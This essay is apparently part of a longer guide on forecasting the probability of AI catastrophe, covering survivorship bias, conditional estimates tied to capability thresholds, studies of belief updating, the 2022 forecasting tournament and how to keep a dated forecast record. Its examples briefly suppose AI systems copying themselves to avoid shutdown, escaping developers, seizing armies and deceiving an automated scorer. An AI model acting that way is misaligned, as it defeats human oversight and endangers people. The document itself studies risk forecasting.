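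None of these bounds covers AI, because they apply only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined over human history. Humanity has survived alongside capable AI for only about three and a half years, if the count starts at GPT-4's release in spring 2023. For a record that short, the method that gave 1 in 87,000 for natural risks would show only that the yearly risk from AI is probably below 48%. Nearly everyone already believes that, so even if survival is valid evidence, the record is still too short to lower most estimates of P(doom) by much.

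### Disasters that leave witnesses

The puzzle arises only for events that leave nobody to observe them. In the model of Ćirković and colleagues, if everyone is sure to survive a catastrophe, Q and the ratio are both 1, so the record is not biased.

To see how quickly the problem shrinks, suppose the two hypotheses concern a serious AI disaster instead of extinction. The chance of such a disaster in the next decade is 50% on one hypothesis and 1% on the other, and the decade passes without one. Ordinary updating lowers the dangerous hypothesis to 34%, however deadly the disaster would have been. A believer in the shadow considers only futures with survivors, and her answer depends on how often the disaster would kill everyone:

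| Chance that the disaster kills everyone | Dangerous hypothesis, on the shadow argument |
|---|---|
| 0% | 33.6% |
| 1% | 33.7% |
| 10% | 34.7% |
| 50% | 40.1% |
| 90% | 47.6% |
| 100% | 50% |

Even a disaster with a one in ten chance of killing everyone makes a difference of only about one percentage point. Warning shots fall near the top of the table. If an AI system escaped from its developer, or caused an epidemic that killed 100,000 people, billions of people would still be alive to observe it. Forecasters on both sides of the dispute can therefore treat the absence of such events as evidence of safety.

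The same is true of the threshold in the running example. Nobody has to die for evaluators to report that a model can copy itself, so if 2030 ends with no such report, the forecaster should lower her estimate to 5.7% whatever she thinks of the shadow argument. Some futures that reach her threshold end in extinction, but this biases what she observes only if the extinction comes before she can check the result. If it comes in 2060, people will have had 30 years to see that AI reached the threshold.

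A threshold such as "an AI system seizes control of the world's major armies" is different, because extinction might follow within days. If she accepts the shadow argument, she should lower her estimate less when the deadline passes and that threshold has not been reached. She can avoid the problem by choosing an earlier sign of the same danger, such as an AI system's failed attempt to get into a military network.

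## Checking whether forecasters updated as they said they would

Nobody seems to have compared people's conditional estimates of AI catastrophe with their estimates after learning whether AI had reached the threshold. McCaslin and colleagues suggest doing this as their questions start to resolve in 2030, but the comparison would probably detect only large departures from what the experts had forecast. On average, their experts gave the 2030 thresholds a 42% chance of being reached and said that reaching one would multiply their estimates by 1.2. An expert at the group's average of 17% would therefore go to about 20% if AI reached the threshold and about 14.5% if it didn't. Only four to six experts rated each question, and Carlsmith's estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood, so a change of three points would be easy to miss.

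The only evidence so far is the change between two of the study's surveys, when two of seven superforecasters roughly quadrupled their estimates and the other five didn't change theirs. No deadline had passed, so this doesn't test anyone's conditional estimates. Each of the seven should have given at most a 25% chance to their estimate ever quadrupling, so two out of seven is about the most anyone should expect. It is a little harder to explain why the other five didn't change their estimates. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance to news in the next few months that would quadruple her estimate should lower it by a third if the news doesn't come. Perhaps the five had thought such news very unlikely, or perhaps someone at 0.1% doesn't bother to report 0.07%.

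### Supposing an event and learning of it

When a forecaster gives a conditional estimate, she supposes that something has happened. If she later learns that it has happened, and learns nothing else, she should give the same estimate if she is coherent. In experiments, people who suppose something and people who learn it give different estimates.

In *Updating*, Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012) asked 60 Princeton students about swing states in the 1992 US presidential election. Some students saw on a website whether Bill Clinton had won one state, then estimated the chance that he had the same result in another. Others only supposed the first result, and a third group heard nothing about the first state. The average estimates were 51% with no information, 53% after supposing and 64% after learning. The two states had gone the same way in 60% of the pairs, so the first result was useful evidence,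 but the students who only supposed it barely used it. Their estimates implied a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, compared with 1.7 for those who learned it.

The students who were asked to suppose a fact, rather than shown it, were also less accurate when the correct answer could be found by counting. Both groups saw a deck of 20 cards, each with a dog or a duck on one half and a green or yellow square on the other, and drew one face down. Students who saw one half of their card misjudged the probability of what was on the other half by 9 percentage points on average, while those who supposed what was on the first half were off by 16. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people can't imagine what they would think if they really believed the supposition.

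*Contingent Belief Updating* (Aina, Amelio and Brütt, 2024) found a similar problem. A computer picked one of two bags of blue and orange balls and drew a ball, and participants estimated the chance that it had come from each bag. Some saw the ball's color first, while others answered for a color that the computer might have drawn. Answering for one hypothetical color increased the average error by more than half, mostly because people adjusted their estimates too little, and the effect was larger when the ball was strong evidence. Answering for both colors side by side removed the extra error if the two colors were equally strong evidence, but not if one was stronger, because people then treated them as equal. Most of the economists the researchers consulted had expected answering for hypothetical colors to leave accuracy unchanged or improve it.

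An unlikely threshold provides strong evidence if it is reached but weak evidence if it is missed, so most thresholds for P(doom) resemble the case where comparing both answers didn't help. These results suggest that conditional estimates are often too close to the forecaster's current estimate. If the forecaster in the running example learns that an AI system can copy itself and wants to raise her estimate to 25% instead of the planned 20%, she may be correcting for not having fully imagined the event beforehand, rather than overreacting.

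She shouldn't add such a correction automatically, though. The students had no reputation to protect and no earlier opinion about ducks. In both studies, one group supposed the evidence and another learned it, so nobody had committed to an update beforehand. In the biosecurity surveys, experts predicted a fivefold increase, but a later group showed no sign of one. This hints at the opposite problem, that people with settled views may update less than they planned.

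*Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* describes research in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock followed experts as their conditional forecasts of real events appeared to come true or fail, to see how far those who were wrong would defend their old beliefs. CXO Advisory's summary of Tetlock's 2005 book lists three of the defenses: the forecast was off only on timing, it was a close call, or the forecaster had bad luck. Forecasters can easily use all three about AI. For example, a worried forecaster can say that the danger is merely late when the predicted date passes, and a skeptic can call a surprising advance a fluke.

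This defense is sometimes correct, as it was for the near miss in the running example. But that forecaster had also planned a larger drop, to 4%, for years in which no model came close. A forecaster who thinks of near misses only after the deadline has passed has probably made no such plan.

### What the 2022 tournament tested

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to test whether arguments would change people's minds. From June to October 2022, 169 people, 80 of them superforecasters, made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. They explained their forecasts to each other, and FRI offered bonuses for persuasive explanations and for predicting what other participants would say, which is a form of reciprocal scoring. FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, even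 among the most active.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if the participants had been weighing the evidence as Bayes' theorem requires. They think it more likely that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on distant questions where they could not soon be proved wrong. As support, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried others were. The difference between long-run and short-run forecasts is weak evidence, because anyone who expects dangerous AI to arrive after 2030 would forecast the same way.

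Participants who commented on the announcement gave more ordinary explanations, such as hastily written notes and comment threads in which feedback could take more than a week. Another commenter pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Ignoring an argument is also different from ignoring an event. Many of the experts already had considered views on these risks, and someone who has heard an argument before shouldn't move much on hearing it again. The tournament therefore shows that discussion is a poor way to bring the two groups' forecasts closer together, but it doesn't show whether they would keep to their conditional estimates.

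#### Which forecasts were accurate

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that both groups had underestimated what AI would achieve, and that the superforecasters had underestimated it by more. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the AI achievements that later occurred.

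| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four results largely reflect one fact, that language models improved faster than people expected. Treated as one piece of evidence, they favor the experts' view of AI over the superforecasters' by a factor of perhaps 2 to 4. Multiplying the four ratios between the columns would give a factor of about 65, but it would count the same evidence more than once.

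The experts on climate technology did worse than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. The experts also overestimated carbon capture by more than the superforecasters did. Specialists in both fields expected faster change than the superforecasters, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither was more accurate than a forecast that nothing would change or a forecast that current trends would continue.

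Forecasters don't always underestimate AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was about right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two others. It was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, partly because some respondents didn't extrapolate the existing trend and many expected AI companies to be reluctant to report high scores. In 2026, however, FRI said recent benchmark results suggested that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress, even though experts had done better on AI in the tournament.

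#### What this implies for conditional estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether participants' short-range accuracy was related to their estimates of the various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

The evidence on whether better forecasters give lower estimates of catastrophe is weak and mixed. Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates, but that skill may depend more on understanding other forecasters than on understanding AI. One commenter on the announcement noted that Samotsvety and Metaculus, both with strong records, give higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The commenter admitted that this was a very small sample, drawn from the forecasters Scott Alexander singled out in a post about his 2023 forecasting competition.

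The record on AI benchmarks is evidence about P(C), the chance of reaching a threshold, but much weaker evidence about P(U|C), the chance of catastrophe if the threshold is reached. In the adversarial collaboration, the median skeptic had a P(doom) of 0.1%, gave the METR finding a 1% chance and said it would raise the estimate to 1%. Suppose one skeptic held all three views, then decided that superforecasters underestimate AI and raised the finding's chance to 30%. If the conditional estimates stayed the same, this skeptic's P(doom) would rise from 0.1% to about 0.36%. Even if the skeptic were certain of the finding, it would rise only to 1%, far below the worried group's 25%.

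Superforecasters' errors about benchmarks are a good reason to distrust their low probabilities for capability thresholds, but they can't show that the worried group is right about what happens once a threshold is reached. Nobody has tested either group on that. A reader might reasonably take P(C) from whoever has the best record on similar questions and judge the arguments for P(U|C) herself.

### Whether such uncertain numbers can guide policy

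A government may wonder why it should pay attention to any P(doom) estimates if nobody can show whose are better. Harford asks what a sensible estimate would look like, and quotes Hinton's remark that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Harford also doubts that accuracy would be enough. He describes planners at a mainframe manufacturer who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. They could have been exactly right and still failed, because they hadn't seriously considered whether people would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles. He suggests that exchanging P(doom) estimates may be a way of avoiding serious conversations about AI.

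One of FRI's results strengthens the case against relying on these numbers. When it asked members of the public for the odds of extinction instead of a percentage, their estimates were about a million times lower. An FRI employee, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, thought the question's format would affect the tournament's participants less, because most of the experts had already considered the subject and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Another commenter replied that the effect could be a thousand times smaller among superforecasters and still change the results enormously.

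Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, argues for publishing the numbers anyway in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He says people who debate AI policy already assume that the risk is large enough to matter, but rarely state the belief they start from. Once the numbers are public, someone much less worried than the experts can say so and explain what they missed. He compares this to the surveys of inflation expectations that economists have run for decades. He accepts that both experts and superforecasters might be wrong, and says researchers don't know how to get good forecasts of very unlikely events.

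Karger is right that leaving out the numbers doesn't remove the guesses, but that doesn't mean a government should double its spending because an estimate has risen from 5% to 10%. Inflation is also an easier case, because economists soon find out whose forecasts were good.

Conditional forecasts partly answer both objections. Thresholds have deadlines, so people can at least check the estimates of P(C). Choosing a threshold also requires a forecaster to think about how the danger would develop, which Harford's planners failed to do about computing. Karger himself says that officials find it easier to rely on an analyst's account of the important mechanisms than on an unexplained number from a crowd. An official who treats 5% and 10% the same could still use conditional forecasts to decide which tests to fund and when to reconsider a policy.

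The choice between odds and percentages may also distort updates less than it distorts estimates. If percentages make P(U) and P(U|C) too high by the same factor, the relative risk stays the same. Until somebody tests this, a forecaster should use the same format at every review.

### Keeping a record

It is easy to remember an old estimate as closer to the new one than it was. A forecaster who wants to check herself therefore needs a dated record, written before the event and preferably shown to someone else. For the running example it might look like this:

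| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | January 1, 2026 |
| Ultimate question | AI causes human extinction by the end of 2100 |
| Threshold | By the end of 2030, independent evaluators publish a finding that an AI system can copy itself to new machines and avoid shutdown |
| Who decides | METR, or the UK AI Security Institute if METR has closed |
| P(doom) now | 10% |
| Chance of reaching the threshold | 30% |
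| P(doom) if reached | 20% overall: 40% after a fair test by the end of 2027, 16.7% after a later one, 10% on a technicality |
| P(doom) if not reached | 5.7% overall: 10% after a near miss, 4% if no model comes close |
| Consistency check | 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 5.7% = 10% |
| Assumption | Evaluators can test the best models from every leading company |
| Reviews | Every January, after any major incident, and at the deadline |

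At a deadline, she should first decide whether AI has reached the threshold as she worded it, ideally with help from someone who doesn't know her planned estimate. She then writes her new estimate beside the planned one. If they differ, she writes down the reason and how much it is worth. Here are two later entries, the second of them imaginary:

| Date | What happened | Planned P(doom) | New P(doom) | Reason |
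|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | METR reports on the attack on Hugging Face | None | 14.3% | The chance of reaching the threshold rises from 30% to 60%, and the conditional estimates stay the same |
| January 2031 | The deadline passes and no tested model came close | 4% | 5.6% | Two companies refused to let evaluators test their best models |

She gets the 5.6% by giving a 10% chance that one of the untested models could copy itself. Her estimate would be 20% in that case and 4% otherwise, so the weighted average is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 4% = 5.6%. Her reason is good because she had written down in 2026 that she was assuming evaluators would have access, but she now has to defend the 10%.

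A forecaster can learn little from one departure from her plan, but she can look for a pattern across several records. If she planned changes of 10, 6 and 4 percentage points and moved her estimate by 5, 3 and 2, each update was half the size she planned. She should then either trust her conditional estimates more or write ones that imply smaller changes.

The clearest sign that a forecaster hasn't updated as she said she would is that she changes the threshold after the event. Someone who had used FRI's threshold for deceptive AI might decide, after the July 2026 attack, that she never meant it to include fooling an automated scorer. If the wording was bad, she can record that AI reached the threshold, explain why she hardly updated, and write a better one. Editing the old threshold would make it look as if her forecast had never been tested.

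Updates that all go the same way can also be a bad sign, depending on their direction and size. Suppose a forecaster has five unrelated thresholds, each with a 30% chance of being reached. Reaching one would raise her P(doom), and missing one would lower it slightly. She has a 17% chance of missing all five, so five small decreases in a row would be unremarkable. The chance of reaching all five is only about 1 in 400, so five increases in a row would suggest that she had underestimated the chance of such events and that her P(doom) had been too low. A forecaster at 10% should give herself at most a 1 in 6 chance of ever reaching 60%, so a long series of small increases that takes her there is just as suspect.

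Finally, her estimate may not change at all when a deadline passes. If she stays at 10% after the threshold is missed, she can't also stand by the 20% unless she can name other news from the same years that raised her estimate back to 10%. In the running example, that news would have to be about 1.8 times as probable in futures that end in extinction as in those that don't.
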